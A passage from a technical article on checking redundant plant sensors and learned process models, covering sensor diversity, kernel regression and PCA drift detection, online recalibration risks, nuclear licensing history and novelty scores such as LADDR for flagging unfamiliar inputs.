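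The German investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) describes how the flight computers of an Airbus A321 rejected the only accurate sensor of three in 2014. The computers compared each angle-of-attack sensor with the average of all three. Sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. As the aircraft flew faster, the computers treated these angles as too close to a stall and pushed the nose down, until the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. They then rejected sensor 3, and a failure message identified it as faulty. Technicians on the ground suggested that the crew switch off its data unit if necessary, but doing so changed nothing. The technicians then looked at the readings again and suspected the other two sensors. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, regained normal handling and landed safely with all 109 people on board.

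A much simpler check, whether each sensor's reading still varies, might have caught the frozen sensors in both aircraft. A working sensor in a moving airstream or a stirred reactor always shows some variation. If transmitter A shows exactly 80.1 °C for ten minutes, it has probably stopped measuring, whatever B and C show.

### Making the sensors less alike

Engineers can reduce shared errors by choosing sensors that differ in measuring principle, maker, location or calibration date. Each of these differences addresses different causes of these errors, and none would have prevented all the failures described above.

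A different measuring principle is probably the strongest protection, because sensors that rely on different physics are less likely to fail in the same way. If A and B measure the electrical resistance of a platinum wire, C could be a thermocouple, which produces a small voltage that depends on temperature. A different design can help even when the principle is similar. The owner of the Millstone 1 reactor told the regulator that gas would affect one type of level gauge at the plant but not the type used to start the safety systems (NRC *Information Notice No. 92-54*, 1992).

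The drawback of using different types of sensor is that they also disagree when they are working correctly. If the thermocouple lags the reactor temperature by 10 seconds and the other two sensors lag by a minute, then a rise of 0.5 °C per minute produces a difference of 0.4 °C, which is almost half the disagreement limit.

Buying from a second maker would have limited the damage from the oil leaks, and it reduces a plant's dependence on one company's warnings. Inspectors from the NRC (1994) recorded an apparent violation by Rosemount, which from about August 1984 to December 1988 had not told all its customers about the oil loss. But a different brand name is not enough. The NRC pointed out that transmitters sold by another company, Bailey Controls, could contain Rosemount sensing modules in housings of a different colour. Buying from a second maker would not have helped with gas in the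 pipework, and would probably have helped little with water from a hose.

Placing redundant sensors in separate locations helps protect against local faults such as a blocked pipe. The NRC had cautioned operators about relying on level gauges that share one reference leg. At WNP-2, each gauge that could trigger the valves had its own leg, which is why the errors were unequal. In a chemical reactor, however, the temperature may really vary from place to place. If one transmitter is near the cooling surface and another is near the feed inlet, engineers have to measure the normal difference and subtract it before they compare the readings.

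Staggering the calibration dates reveals drift that the transmitters share, at almost no extra cost. Suppose all three transmitters drift upwards by 0.05 °C a month, and technicians calibrate each one every six months. If they calibrate all three on the same day, the transmitters will still agree six months later, but all will read 0.3 °C too high. If they calibrate one every two months, the errors just after a calibration are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 °C. Averaging an hour of one-minute readings reduces the random noise in the difference between two transmitters to about 0.04 °C, so a difference of 0.2 °C is clearly visible. Staggering also exposes a faulty reference thermometer, because the readings of the first transmitter calibrated against it shift relative to the other two that same day. It does not help with errors caused by ice, gas or leaking oil.

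For the example reactor, staggered calibration is the obvious first step, and replacing one transmitter with a thermocouple would be a good second step. Any hardware change needs its own testing. NRC (1994) reports that operators had modified the level gauges at 21 of the 36 affected boiling-water reactors by April 1994, but NRC (1993) had already warned of potential problems with the modifications.

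### What agreement means for the learned model

If the learned model receives the average of the accepted readings, requiring them to agree within 1 °C limits the error one bad transmitter can cause. If A and B are accurate and C is just within the limit, the average is off by a third of a degree, and a reaction rate based on it is off by about 2 per cent. Averaging also reduces the random noise from 0.2 to 0.12 °C.

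Agreement doesn't limit an error that all three transmitters share, such as one from a faulty reference thermometer. It also doesn't show that the model is within its validated range, since three perfect transmitters on a reactor at 88 °C will also agree. Comparing temperatures doesn't check the feed and coolant flows, which have their own sensors.

Rejecting a sensor can disturb the model. As C drifts upwards, it pulls the average up by a third of a degree. When C crosses the limit and the software drops it, the average falls back at once. The model receives a temperature drop that never happened in the reactor, and the controller closes the coolant valve slightly in response. The software can avoid this by reducing C's weight gradually over a few minutes, or by using the middle value instead of the average from the start.

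An average also does not show how many transmitters contributed to it. The model receives the same input whether 80.0 °C is the average of three transmitters or the reading of the only one still accepted, although in the second case no other reading confirms the value. The software should therefore send the monitor the number of accepted transmitters and the spread between their readings, along with the average. Giving the model all three readings separately would not be a good substitute, because they were nearly identical throughout training and the model had few examples of disagreement to learn from.

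Correcting an error that all the sensors share can also make a model's estimates less accurate. If all three transmitters read 1.5 °C too low while engineers were collecting the training data, the model learned to associate a reading of 80 °C with a reactor at 81.5 °C. Its estimates are accurate while the error lasts. Once technicians correct the transmitters, all three agree and are right, but the model receives a temperature 1.5 °C higher than the one it learned for the same conditions. Engineers should keep the calibration records with the training data and test the model again after any correction that moves all the transmitters together.

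## Checking sensors against a model of the plant

If transmitters A and B both read 1.5 °C too low, comparing them with C cannot show which reading is right. Other instruments may be able to, because a hotter reactor warms the coolant more and evaporates more liquid, which raises the pressure in the vessel. Engineers can use readings of coolant temperature and vessel pressure to calculate what a transmitter should show, a method known as analytic redundancy. The residual is the measured value minus the calculated one, and it stays near zero while the sensor works properly and the calculation is right.

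### Estimates from physical equations

In the example reactor, suppose that coolant enters a well-mixed jacket around the vessel at temperature *T*ᵢₙ and leaves at *T*ₒᵤₜ. The heat crossing the vessel wall is proportional to the difference between the reactor temperature *T* and *T*ₒᵤₜ. The heat the coolant carries away is proportional to its flow *F* times its rise in temperature. In steady operation the two are equal, so

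*T* = *T*ₒᵤₜ + (*F*/*k*) × (*T*ₒᵤₜ − *T*ᵢₙ)

The constant *k*, here 100 kg/min, describes how easily heat crosses the wall. If 100 kg/min of coolant enters at 20 °C and leaves at 50 °C, the reactor must be at 80 °C. If transmitter A reads 82 °C, its residual is 2 °C.

The equation works for coolant temperatures the plant has never had, but only while *k* is correct. If deposits on the wall reduce *k* to 90, coolant leaves an 80 °C reactor at 48.4 °C. The equation with the old *k* then gives a reactor temperature of 76.8 °C, so a transmitter that reads correctly has a residual of 3.2 °C.

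The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008), written by University of Tennessee researchers, concluded that physical models had not yet proved accurate enough to check calibration. Plants wear and change until they no longer match their design equations. Most monitoring systems therefore estimate readings from past plant records.

### Kernel regression

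A common way to do this is auto-associative kernel regression. "Auto-associative" means that the model takes in a group of readings and estimates each of those same readings. It stores records from times when the instruments were working properly and makes its estimates by averaging the records most like the present readings, without using a fitted equation.

Real systems store hundreds of records, but three are enough to show the method. The plant collected these with coolant entering at 20 °C and flowing at 100 kg/min.

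| Record | Transmitter A | Coolant outlet | Vessel pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 °C | 48 °C | 1.8 bar |
| 2 | 80 °C | 50 °C | 2.0 bar |
| 3 | 84 °C | 52 °C | 2.2 bar |

The reactor is now at 80 °C, but A has drifted up by 2 °C. The three readings are 82 °C, 50 °C and 2.0 bar.

First, the software calculates the distance from these readings to each record. Degrees and bars are not comparable, so it divides each difference by a typical step for that variable, here 4 °C, 2 °C and 0.2 bar. The scaled differences from record 3 are −0.5, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 2.25, and the distance *d* is the square root, 1.5.

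Next, a function called the kernel turns each distance into a weight. The usual choice is a bell-shaped curve:

*w* = exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With *h* = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Record | Distance | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.119 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.882 | 66.5% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.325 | 24.5% |

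The estimate for each variable is the average of its stored values, weighted by these shares. For transmitter A it is

0.090 × 76 + 0.665 × 80 + 0.245 × 84 = 80.6 °C

so the residual is 82 − 80.6 = 1.4 °C. The same shares give 50.3 °C for the coolant outlet and 2.03 bar for the pressure.

The model's estimate depends a good deal on the bandwidth, *h*. Suppose that every instrument is healthy and the reactor is at 81 °C, a quarter of the way from record 2 to record 3. With *h* = 1, the model estimates 80.9 °C. With *h* = 0.5, record 2 gets nearly all the weight and the estimate is 80.2 °C. With *h* = 3, the weights are almost equal, so the estimate moves towards the average of all the records and is also 80.2 °C. In both of these last two cases, a healthy transmitter has a residual of 0.8 °C. Engineers usually try several bandwidths on healthy records that they held back from the model, and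 keep the one with the smallest error.

The stored records must themselves be sound, because a sensor error already present in them produces no residual.

### When one bad sensor spoils the other estimates

Transmitter A was wrong by 2 °C, but its residual was only 1.4 °C. A's own reading helped to set the weights, so the drift pulled the estimate up by 0.6 °C, or 31 per cent of the error. If the estimate follows a fraction *S* of a drift, the residual shows only 1 − *S* of it. To produce a residual of size *U*, the sensor must therefore drift by

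*U* / (1 − *S*)

With *S* = 0.31, A must drift by 1.45 °C before its residual reaches 1 °C.

The drift also affected the estimates for the healthy instruments, an effect called spillover. The coolant thermometer correctly read 50 °C, but its estimate rose to 50.3 °C, giving it a residual of −0.3 °C. If its alarm limit were 0.25 °C, a technician might recalibrate a thermometer that was working correctly.

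Both effects can be large. The NRC review tested kernel regression on four simulated signals, shifting each in turn by up to two standard deviations. The estimates followed between 62 and 84 per cent of the drift in the faulty signal, and the average spillover into the others was between 7 and 22 per cent. This was a hard case because only two of the four signals were closely related, and the review warns against using the results to rank methods. The test does show that adding loosely related sensors to a group gives poor protection.

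One remedy is to leave each sensor out of its own estimate, though this makes spillover worse. If the model estimates A from the coolant outlet and the pressure alone, it gets 80.0 °C, and A's residual is the full 2 °C. But the coolant estimate now depends only on A and the pressure, so A has more influence on it, and the coolant thermometer's residual grows from −0.3 to −0.4 °C.

It is better to continue for one more step, in which the software removes the sensor with the largest scaled residual from the group and recalculates everything. Without A, the other two readings match record 2, and their residuals fall to zero. This works well for a single fault, but two sensors drifting together can make a working one appear faulty.

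Another option is to measure distance by summing absolute differences instead of squared differences, which reduces the influence of one very wrong reading. Some researchers first compress the readings into a few underlying variables and look for drift there. In *A Methodology for Online Sensor Recalibration* (2022), Ramuhalli, Muhlheim and colleagues used a separate model for the sensor they were checking, with other sensors as its inputs. They acknowledge that using one model per measurement scales poorly, since a nuclear plant can have up to 2,400 sensors.

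### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a set of readings normally varies. In the three stored records, temperature, coolant outlet and pressure rise and fall together, so the records lie on one line in a three-dimensional chart of the scaled values. That line is the first principal component. With dozens of sensors, engineers keep enough components to account for most of the variation, often 95 per cent.

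PCA monitoring uses two alarm statistics. *Q* is the squared distance from the readings to the nearest point on the line (or, with more components, in the space they span), so it rises when the readings no longer follow their usual relation. *T*² measures how far that nearest point is from the average along the line, relative to the normal spread. It rises when the relation holds but the values are extreme.

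| Situation | *Q* | *T*² |
|---|---|---|
| The three stored records | 0 | At most 1 |
| Reactor at 80 °C, A reads 82 °C | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Reactor at 88 °C, all sensors healthy | 0 | 4 |

Both statistics are needed to tell a drifting sensor from an unusually hot reactor. PCA is also quick to calculate. Kim and Zhang (2025), in *A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants*, compared it with neural networks on 239 simulated plant variables. PCA's main weakness is that it assumes straight-line relations. If the readings follow a curve, they can be far from the line even when nothing is wrong. PCA also has spillover, because a change in any one reading shifts the nearest point on the line.

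### How well the methods did in tests

The most detailed test in the NRC review used 13 flow, level and pressure sensors from the steam system of a working nuclear plant. The researchers took a reading every ten minutes for about two weeks of steady operation. They gave the kernel model 200 stored records, then added an artificial drift to one feedwater flow sensor. The drift grew from zero to 1 per cent over 200 readings, and the system raised a consistent alarm from the 105th reading, when the drift was about 0.5 per cent.

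That figure is impressive, but it partly reflects a cautious alarm rule. The system raised an alarm when the residual's margin of uncertainty reached the 1 per cent limit, and the margin for this sensor was about half a per cent. For one steam flow sensor the margin was 0.93 per cent, so almost any drift would have set off the alarm. The researchers also had to smooth the residuals first, because noise alone otherwise took the margin past the limit on a sensor with no drift. Smoothing does little harm here because calibration drift is slow.

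The stated margins were fairly reliable for kernel regression. They were meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, and they contained the smoothed reading 88 per cent of the time. The margins for a neural network doing the same job contained it 26 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute some of these shortfalls to imperfect smoothing, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between two methods tested on the same data.

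Sensors are easiest to check when a plant runs steadily at full power, but many plants now change their output to follow demand. Kernel regression compares readings from a single moment, so a healthy sensor that lags behind the others can look faulty during a fast change.

*On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* (2017) examined this problem on a laboratory flow loop with temperature and flow sensors. The researchers built three kernel regression models, one for each group of closely related sensors, and trained them on planned changes in operation. They introduced sensor and process faults and tried two alarm methods. One compared the residual and its uncertainty with a limit, and the other was the sequential probability ratio test, which accumulates evidence over successive readings. They concluded that kernel regression can detect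 both types of fault during such changes if engineers pair it with a suitable alarm method. Because the models were trained on the planned changes, the result supports including transients in the stored records but does not show that the method can handle a new kind of transient.

### From early systems to licence amendments

Nuclear plants had practical reasons to develop these methods. US technicians traditionally recalibrated safety-related sensors at every refuelling outage. Most of that work was unnecessary, since more than 90 per cent of transmitters stayed within tolerance for a whole fuel cycle, according to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* (Coble, Meyer and colleagues, 2012). Each calibration cost $3,000 to $6,000, and a plant typically had 50 to 150 to do. The work sometimes caused faults, for example when a technician left a valve closed.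 A sensor that drifted just after an outage could also go unnoticed until the next one.

According to the NRC review, work on monitoring sensors with models of this kind began at the University of Tennessee in the early 1980s. Argonne National Laboratory developed the Multivariate State Estimation Technique later that decade. The review shows that this technique is kernel regression with the weights normalised differently. The Halden project in Norway introduced a neural-network system in 1995. Meanwhile, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry body, developed a simpler program that took a weighted average of redundant sensors. Two US plants, Catawba and V.C. Summer, used it for troubleshooting.

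In 1998 EPRI asked the NRC to accept online monitoring as grounds for calibrating sensors less often. Under its proposal, technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group at every outage, and every sensor at least once in eight years. The NRC accepted the general concept in July 2000 but set 14 requirements, several of them about the uncertainty of the estimates, that each plant would have to meet in its own licence amendment. The NRC endorsed no particular algorithm, and in 2007 it still considered neural networks too unpredictable for this use.

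Twelve years after that acceptance, Coble and colleagues found that no US plant had obtained an amendment. But online monitoring had already shortened one refuelling outage at Sizewell B by several days, according to the NRC review.

The US deadlock ended with a narrower proposal from a Tennessee company, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS). In July 2020 AMS submitted a method for pressure, level and flow transmitters to the NRC, which approved it in August 2021. As Ramuhalli and colleagues explain, the method checks groups of redundant transmitters for drift. The approval requires a maximum interval between manual calibrations, in case all the transmitters in a group drift together.

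Plants have since begun to use it. AMS reports that the NRC has approved amendments for six reactor units and that operators have submitted requests for 11 more. Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025) covers seven reactors at four sites in Florida, Wisconsin and New Hampshire, some or all of which may be among the 11. The company filed it on 29 October 2025 and asked for a decision within a year of the NRC accepting it for review. Technicians at these plants would calibrate a transmitter when monitoring indicated a need, using the same manual procedure as before.

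This record is good evidence for comparing redundant transmitters, but much weaker evidence for using kernel regression or other learned models. The method at Sizewell B also averages redundant sensors. These approvals are not a precedent for checking a single transmitter in a chemical plant against a learned model of the process.

### Correcting a sensor while the plant runs

If a model can estimate how far a sensor has drifted, software could subtract the error and leave the sensor in service, which is called online recalibration. Ramuhalli and colleagues tested this on a laboratory flow loop. A neural network with a memory of recent readings estimated the reading of one differential-pressure sensor from pressures and temperatures elsewhere in the loop. When the actual reading differed from the estimate by more than 1 per cent of the sensor's span, the software treated the sensor as drifting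 and shifted its calibration curve to match the estimate.

In two tests with an altered calibration, the corrected readings had normalised errors of 2.9 and 3.6 per cent compared with normal operation. In a third test, with a blocked pressure line, the error was 3.1 per cent. Most of the large errors occurred while the loop was changing operating level. All three figures are above the 1 per cent trigger, so correcting a small drift may not improve the reading, although the percentages may not have the same base as the trigger.

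The correction is also valid only over the range in which the plant has been running. Data from 75 to 85 °C can show how far transmitter A is off at 80 °C, but not at the 95 °C trip limit. A manual calibration can cover the whole span because the technician applies known inputs.

A more serious danger is that the software may "correct" a sensor that is right. In the earlier example of the reactor with deposits on its wall, the sensors correctly measure a reactor temperature of 80 °C, a pressure of 2.0 bar and a coolant outlet temperature of 48.4 °C. The kernel model predicts an outlet temperature of 49.5 °C, and the outlet thermometer has the largest scaled residual. Recalibration would add 1.1 °C to its reading, and repeating the process would bring it close to the usual 50 °C. This would hide the evidence that heat was passing through the wall less easily, and the operators would see a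 normal reading while the reactor continued to lose cooling capacity.

The result could be worse if the software used the physical equation with the old value of *k*, because it would lower transmitter A's reading by 3.2 °C. The controller could then let the reactor warm to about 83 °C while the display still showed 80 °C.

Ramuhalli and colleagues assume that several sensors are unlikely to drift at once, so they interpret simultaneous drift as a process change. That assumption is reasonable, but the deposits changed only one of the three readings, so this rule would not identify them as a process change. A plant that uses online recalibration should keep the uncorrected readings, log each correction and cap the total correction. A technician should check the sensor against a reference instrument before the total reaches that cap. The protection system should not use corrected values.

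### The checking model has a validated range too

Like a random forest, kernel regression cannot produce an estimate outside the range of its stored values. If the reactor is at 88 °C, the three-record model estimates 84.0 °C. Transmitter A then has a residual of 4 °C, and the other two healthy instruments also read well above their estimates. Because all three residuals are positive, an engineer might guess that the reactor is hotter than in any stored record.

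A new operating mode can be much harder to recognise. Suppose that in winter the coolant enters at 15 °C instead of 20 °C. With the reactor at 80 °C and the pressure at 2.0 bar, the coolant now leaves at 47.5 °C. The model predicts 49.2 °C, so the coolant thermometer appears to be faulty. A thermometer that had drifted down by 2.5 °C in summer would produce the same three readings, so no calculation based on those readings alone could tell the two cases apart. The NRC review mentions unusually cold cooling water among the changes that make purely data-driven models unreliable.

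The missing information is the inlet temperature. With it, the physical equation gives 47.5 + (47.5 − 15) = 80 °C, which matches transmitter A. The review describes hybrid models that use stored records in familiar conditions and physical equations elsewhere. It found that the nuclear industry was not testing them because they require an accurate physical model.

Real plants also change in ways that are harder to identify. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training* (2025), Ifeanyi and Coble tried to detect debris on a pump screen at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, using 69 signals. They trained three kinds of model on healthy ten-day periods. All three did very well when the training and test data came from the same year. When the models were trained on data from 2014 and tested on the same months of 2018, PCA did worst overall, and a neural network that reconstructs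 its inputs missed many of the faults. The third method, which measures how far a period is from the centre of the healthy data, classified every period correctly, but only after the researchers adjusted its alarm threshold. This result is tentative because the 2018 data contained only four faulty periods.

A checking model therefore needs its own written range, as the model that estimates concentration does. In the three-record example, that range would include a coolant flow near 100 kg/min and an inlet temperature near 20 °C. When the plant is outside the range, the software should report the sensors' condition as unknown rather than as faulty.

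The Halden system includes a module that measures how far the present readings are from the training data. A large distance can mean that the plant has moved outside the range of that data or that a sensor has drifted badly. To find out which, staff can look for evidence from outside the model, such as a change of coolant supply recorded in the production log or a reading from a portable thermometer held against the outlet pipe.

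## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Even when these checks show that every sensor is sound, the plant may be in a state that is missing from the learned model's training data. To detect this, a monitor gives each input a novelty score, which rises as the input becomes less like the training data, and triggers an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Computing the score doesn't require a laboratory result.

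Engineers can calculate such a score in several ways, and these can rank the same two inputs in opposite order.

### Distance from the training data

The simplest score is the distance from the input to the nearest training record. As with kernel regression, the variables need a common scale. On the scale from −1 to +1 used earlier, the high-feed, low-coolant case (60 and 80 kg/min) has *f* = 1 and *w* = −1. The temperature, 80 °C, is in the middle of its range and adds nothing to the distance.

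In training, the coolant flow stayed within 4 kg/min of twice the feed, which means that *w* stayed within 0.2 of *f*. If the records fill this band, the nearest one has a feed of 51 kg/min and a coolant flow of 98, or *f* = 0.1 and *w* = −0.1. The distance is

√((1 − 0.1)² + (−1 + 0.1)²) = √(0.81 + 0.81) = 1.27

If healthy readings usually fall within 0.05 of some record, a distance of 1.27 is far too large to be chance. But one stray record makes any reading near it look familiar. Averaging the distances to the nearest five or ten records reduces this problem.

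The Mahalanobis distance needs only the average and spread of the training data, so the monitor doesn't have to search through every record. It measures how many standard deviations separate an input from the average, allowing for the way the variables move together. If the feed rates in training were spread evenly between 40 and 60 kg/min, their standard deviation was 5.8. The gap between the coolant flow and twice the feed had a standard deviation of about 2.3. In the high-feed, low-coolant case, the feed is 10 kg/min above average, or 1.7 standard deviations, and the coolant flow is 40 kg/min below twice the feed, or 17.3 standard deviations. The feed and the gap varied independently, so the Mahalanobis distance is

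√(1.7² + 17.3²) = 17.4

A feed of 60 with the usual coolant flow of 120 has a distance of only 1.7, although on the scaled chart both inputs are equally far from the average. (The *T*² statistic from principal component analysis is the square of this distance, calculated only along the main directions of variation.)

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cluster. In the earlier example of two products, one was made at a feed of 40 to 45 kg/min and the other at 55 to 60. An input with a feed of 50 and a coolant flow of 100 is exactly at the average of the training data, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although the nearest record is 0.58 away.

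### Density, reconstruction and disagreement

A density score measures how crowded the training data are around the input. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) estimates density as *k* divided by the total distance to the *k* nearest points, then divides the average density of those neighbours by the density at the point. The paper uses sample predictions from a network as the neighbours, but the formula works equally well with training records. In the high-feed, low-coolant case, five neighbours about 1.3 away give a density of 5/6.5, or 0.77. If those neighbours are 0.05 from their own neighbours, their density is 20 and the ratio is 26. In a sparse region where records are normally 0.3 apart, a reading 0.3 away has a ratio of 1 and passes, whereas a fixed distance limit of 0.2 would reject it.

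Reconstruction error is the difference between a set of readings and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to restore them. Engineers train it on normal data, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar readings badly. The *Q* statistic applies the same idea with a linear model. Nasim, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical and Neural Network for Real Sensor-Data-Driven Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Applications*, tried an autoencoder on 12,188 thermocouple readings from a furnace at Idaho National Laboratory. They added spikes to 1 per cent of the readings, and the autoencoder caught 97 per cent of those large enough to count as anomalies. Spikes are easy to detect and are better classed as sensor faults, so the false alarms are more relevant to detecting novelty. They all came before the furnace reached a steady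 state, a period that made up less than 2 per cent of the experiment, and a novelty score ought to rise when conditions are that rare in the data.

A different method detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how much the estimates of several models disagree. Engineers train the models on the same data from different random starting points. Training makes their estimates agree where records are plentiful, but they can differ elsewhere. In the reactor, the models −*f*, −3*f* + 2*w* and −0.5*f* − 0.5*w* all fit data in which the two flows rise and fall together. With high feed and low coolant they give −1, −5 and 0, which have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But if the training method favours small weights, every model may end up close to −0.5*f* − 0.5*w*. They would then agree on an estimate of 0, which is 5 points too high.

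The table compares four of these scores for three inputs at 80 °C. The hypothetical autoencoder in this example rebuilds any pair of flows as the nearest point where coolant flow is exactly twice feed flow.

| | Feed 60, coolant 120 | Feed 60, coolant 80 | Feed 70, coolant 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest record | 0 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.7 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
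| Disagreement among three models | 0 | 2.2 points | 0 |
| Actual error of the model −*f* | 0 | 4 points | 0, if the formula still holds |

A feed of 70 with a coolant flow of 140 is further from the nearest record than the dangerous case is, but it follows the usual relation between the flows. Reconstruction error and disagreement therefore don't show that the reactor has never run at such a high rate.

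### LADDR, a score that decays with distance

A raw distance has no natural cut-off. *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023) converts it into a score between 0 and 1 called relative reliability. The method, Laplacian distributed decay for reliability (LADDR), works much like the density check by Christensen and colleagues. The score is 1 at a training record and falls exponentially with distance.

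Engineers set the rate of decay for each variable by choosing an extrapolation diameter, the width of the curve around a record at a score of 0.2. If *r* is half this diameter and *d* is the distance to the nearest record, then

score = 0.2^(*d*/*r*)

In the paper's illustration, a variable runs from 0 to 1, the training record is at 0.5 and the diameter is 0.36, so inputs of 0.32 and 0.68 score 0.2. The score reaches 0.5 when *d* is 0.43 times *r*, or about 0.08, so a monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts inputs from 0.42 to 0.58. Someone choosing a diameter can easily overlook that the accepted zone is less than half as wide.

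Chen and colleagues use 0.5 as the cut-off and describe it as arbitrary. By the nearest-record formula, lowering it to 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying every diameter by 2.3, so engineers mainly have to get the diameters right. With several variables, the method divides each difference by that variable's own *r* and combines the results as in an ordinary distance. The researchers map the score by adding the curves from all the records, so a point in a gap between records scores higher than a point equally far outside them.

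Suppose engineers choose a diameter of 0.4 for each scaled flow in the example reactor. The high-feed, low-coolant case is 1.27 from the nearest record and scores 0.00004. The result is less clear near the edge of the data. At a feed of 50 kg/min, a coolant flow of 94 scores 0.57 and passes, while 92 scores 0.32 and fails. The model's errors in these two cases are 0.6 and 0.8 points. The formula doesn't account for how much error the plant can tolerate, so engineers would have to compare the estimates with laboratory results and adjust the diameters accordingly.

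LADDR can also include the quantity the model predicts as an extra variable. A prediction then scores badly if no training record combines similar inputs with a similar result, even when the inputs alone resemble the training data.

### The loss-of-flow test

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on simulations of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, in which two pumps drive liquid sodium through the core. In each simulated accident, one pump slows down and the control system speeds up the other. Instruments generally cannot reach the centre of the fuel, so a neural network estimates the peak temperature there from the total flow and the temperature of the sodium in the upper part of the vessel. They counted a prediction as right if it was within 10 °C of the simulated value. They deliberately made the network inaccurate so that LADDR would have many errors to detect.

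The milder set contained 1,024 accidents in which the failing pump kept at least 51.6 per cent of its normal speed. The researchers used a tenth of these data for training and the rest for testing. They did not train on another 250 accidents, in which the pump fell to 38.7 per cent of its normal speed or less.

| | Milder accidents | Severe accidents, never used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
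| Wrong but accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Wrong and rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Right but rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Share of all predictions that were wrong | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Share of accepted predictions that were wrong | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Share of right predictions that LADDR rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |
| Share of wrong predictions that LADDR accepted | 13.5% | 10.3% |

In the severe accidents, LADDR cut the error rate among usable predictions from about 27 per cent to 5.5 per cent, but it also discarded 35.5 per cent of the correct predictions and let through about 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

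The paper calls the 5.5 per cent figure "peril". It is the 400 accepted errors divided by all 7,265 accepted predictions, and an operator can use it to judge how far to trust a prediction that has passed the filter. The 10 per cent figure is the same 400 divided by all 3,887 wrong predictions, which is how often the monitor misses an error. Engineers can use it to assess the monitor itself. Peril depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If LADDR accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in this test, peril would be 0.16 per cent for a model that was wrong 1 per cent of the time and 39 per cent for one that was wrong 80 per cent of the time. The monitor would miss 10 per cent of the errors in both cases.

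Two problems weaken the test as evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The network was wrong almost as often in the milder accidents as in the severe ones, so most of its errors probably occurred because it was a poor model, not because it was extrapolating. Successive moments in one accident are also very similar, so the 14,535 predictions for the severe accidents amount to far fewer independent cases.

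Much of LADDR's success may come from its check on the predicted fuel temperature. When the researchers tuned the diameters for three different goals, only the one for fuel temperature changed, while those for the two inputs stayed at 0.0254 of the scaled range. Widening the fuel temperature diameter from 0.064 to 0.113 raised peril from zero to 11.6 per cent and lowered the share of correct predictions rejected from 10.5 per cent to zero. Because LADDR stores the true fuel temperature for every nearby record, it is close to being a second model, much like the kernel regression used to check sensors.

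### What has followed

The same researchers presented LADDR at a second conference in 2023. In their paper, *Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions*, they proposed using LADDR's rejections to detect both gradual and sudden changes in operating conditions. The 2024 journal version, *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions*, cites three older papers on choosing the bandwidth of a density estimate, which is essentially the problem of choosing an extrapolation diameter. Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024), in *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, proposed basing the distance on the variance of each input and planned to try this on models that predict categories and models that predict numbers.

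In *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023) tested disagreement on simulated loss-of-flow accidents in the same reactor. In their harder case, they trained ten networks with a memory of recent readings and used the standard deviation of the ten predictions as the disagreement score. They first set the limits for disagreement and error at the 99th percentile of the training data. With these limits, the monitor accepted 12 per cent of the wrong predictions.

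The researchers then tuned both limits. With an error limit of 1.5 °C and a much higher limit on disagreement, the monitor accepted 3 of 5,805 wrong predictions and rejected 86 of 5,773 right ones. This is close to perfect, but they tuned the limits on the same accidents they used to test the monitor. When they kept the disagreement limit within the range seen in training, the monitor accepted no wrong predictions but rejected 27 per cent of the right ones. A plant would be closer to this second case, because it cannot tune its limits on future accidents. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) later included data coverage in a broader evaluation of how far to trust such a model.

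Much of the research since then concerns other kinds of model. Dario and colleagues note that most detectors were designed for image classifiers. Many use the classifier's confidence in its chosen category, which a model that outputs a single concentration doesn't have. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, adds that scores attached to an already trained model take little compute but often work poorly when manufacturing data shift over time. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) is closer to the needs of a chemical plant because it covers types of fault absent from the training data, in plants with several operating modes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites a proposal to combine novelty detection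 with conformal prediction, which sets thresholds with a guaranteed error rate under stated assumptions.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The main objection to all these scores is that they measure how unfamiliar an input is, while a plant needs to know whether the model's output is wrong. A model can be right on an unfamiliar input or wrong on a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) used image classifiers to test how much this matters.

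They first showed that there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so where to draw the line is a choice. A classifier that was right on 94 per cent of ordinary photographs was right on 80 per cent after a moderate increase in brightness, 55 per cent after a larger increase and 38 per cent after an even larger one.

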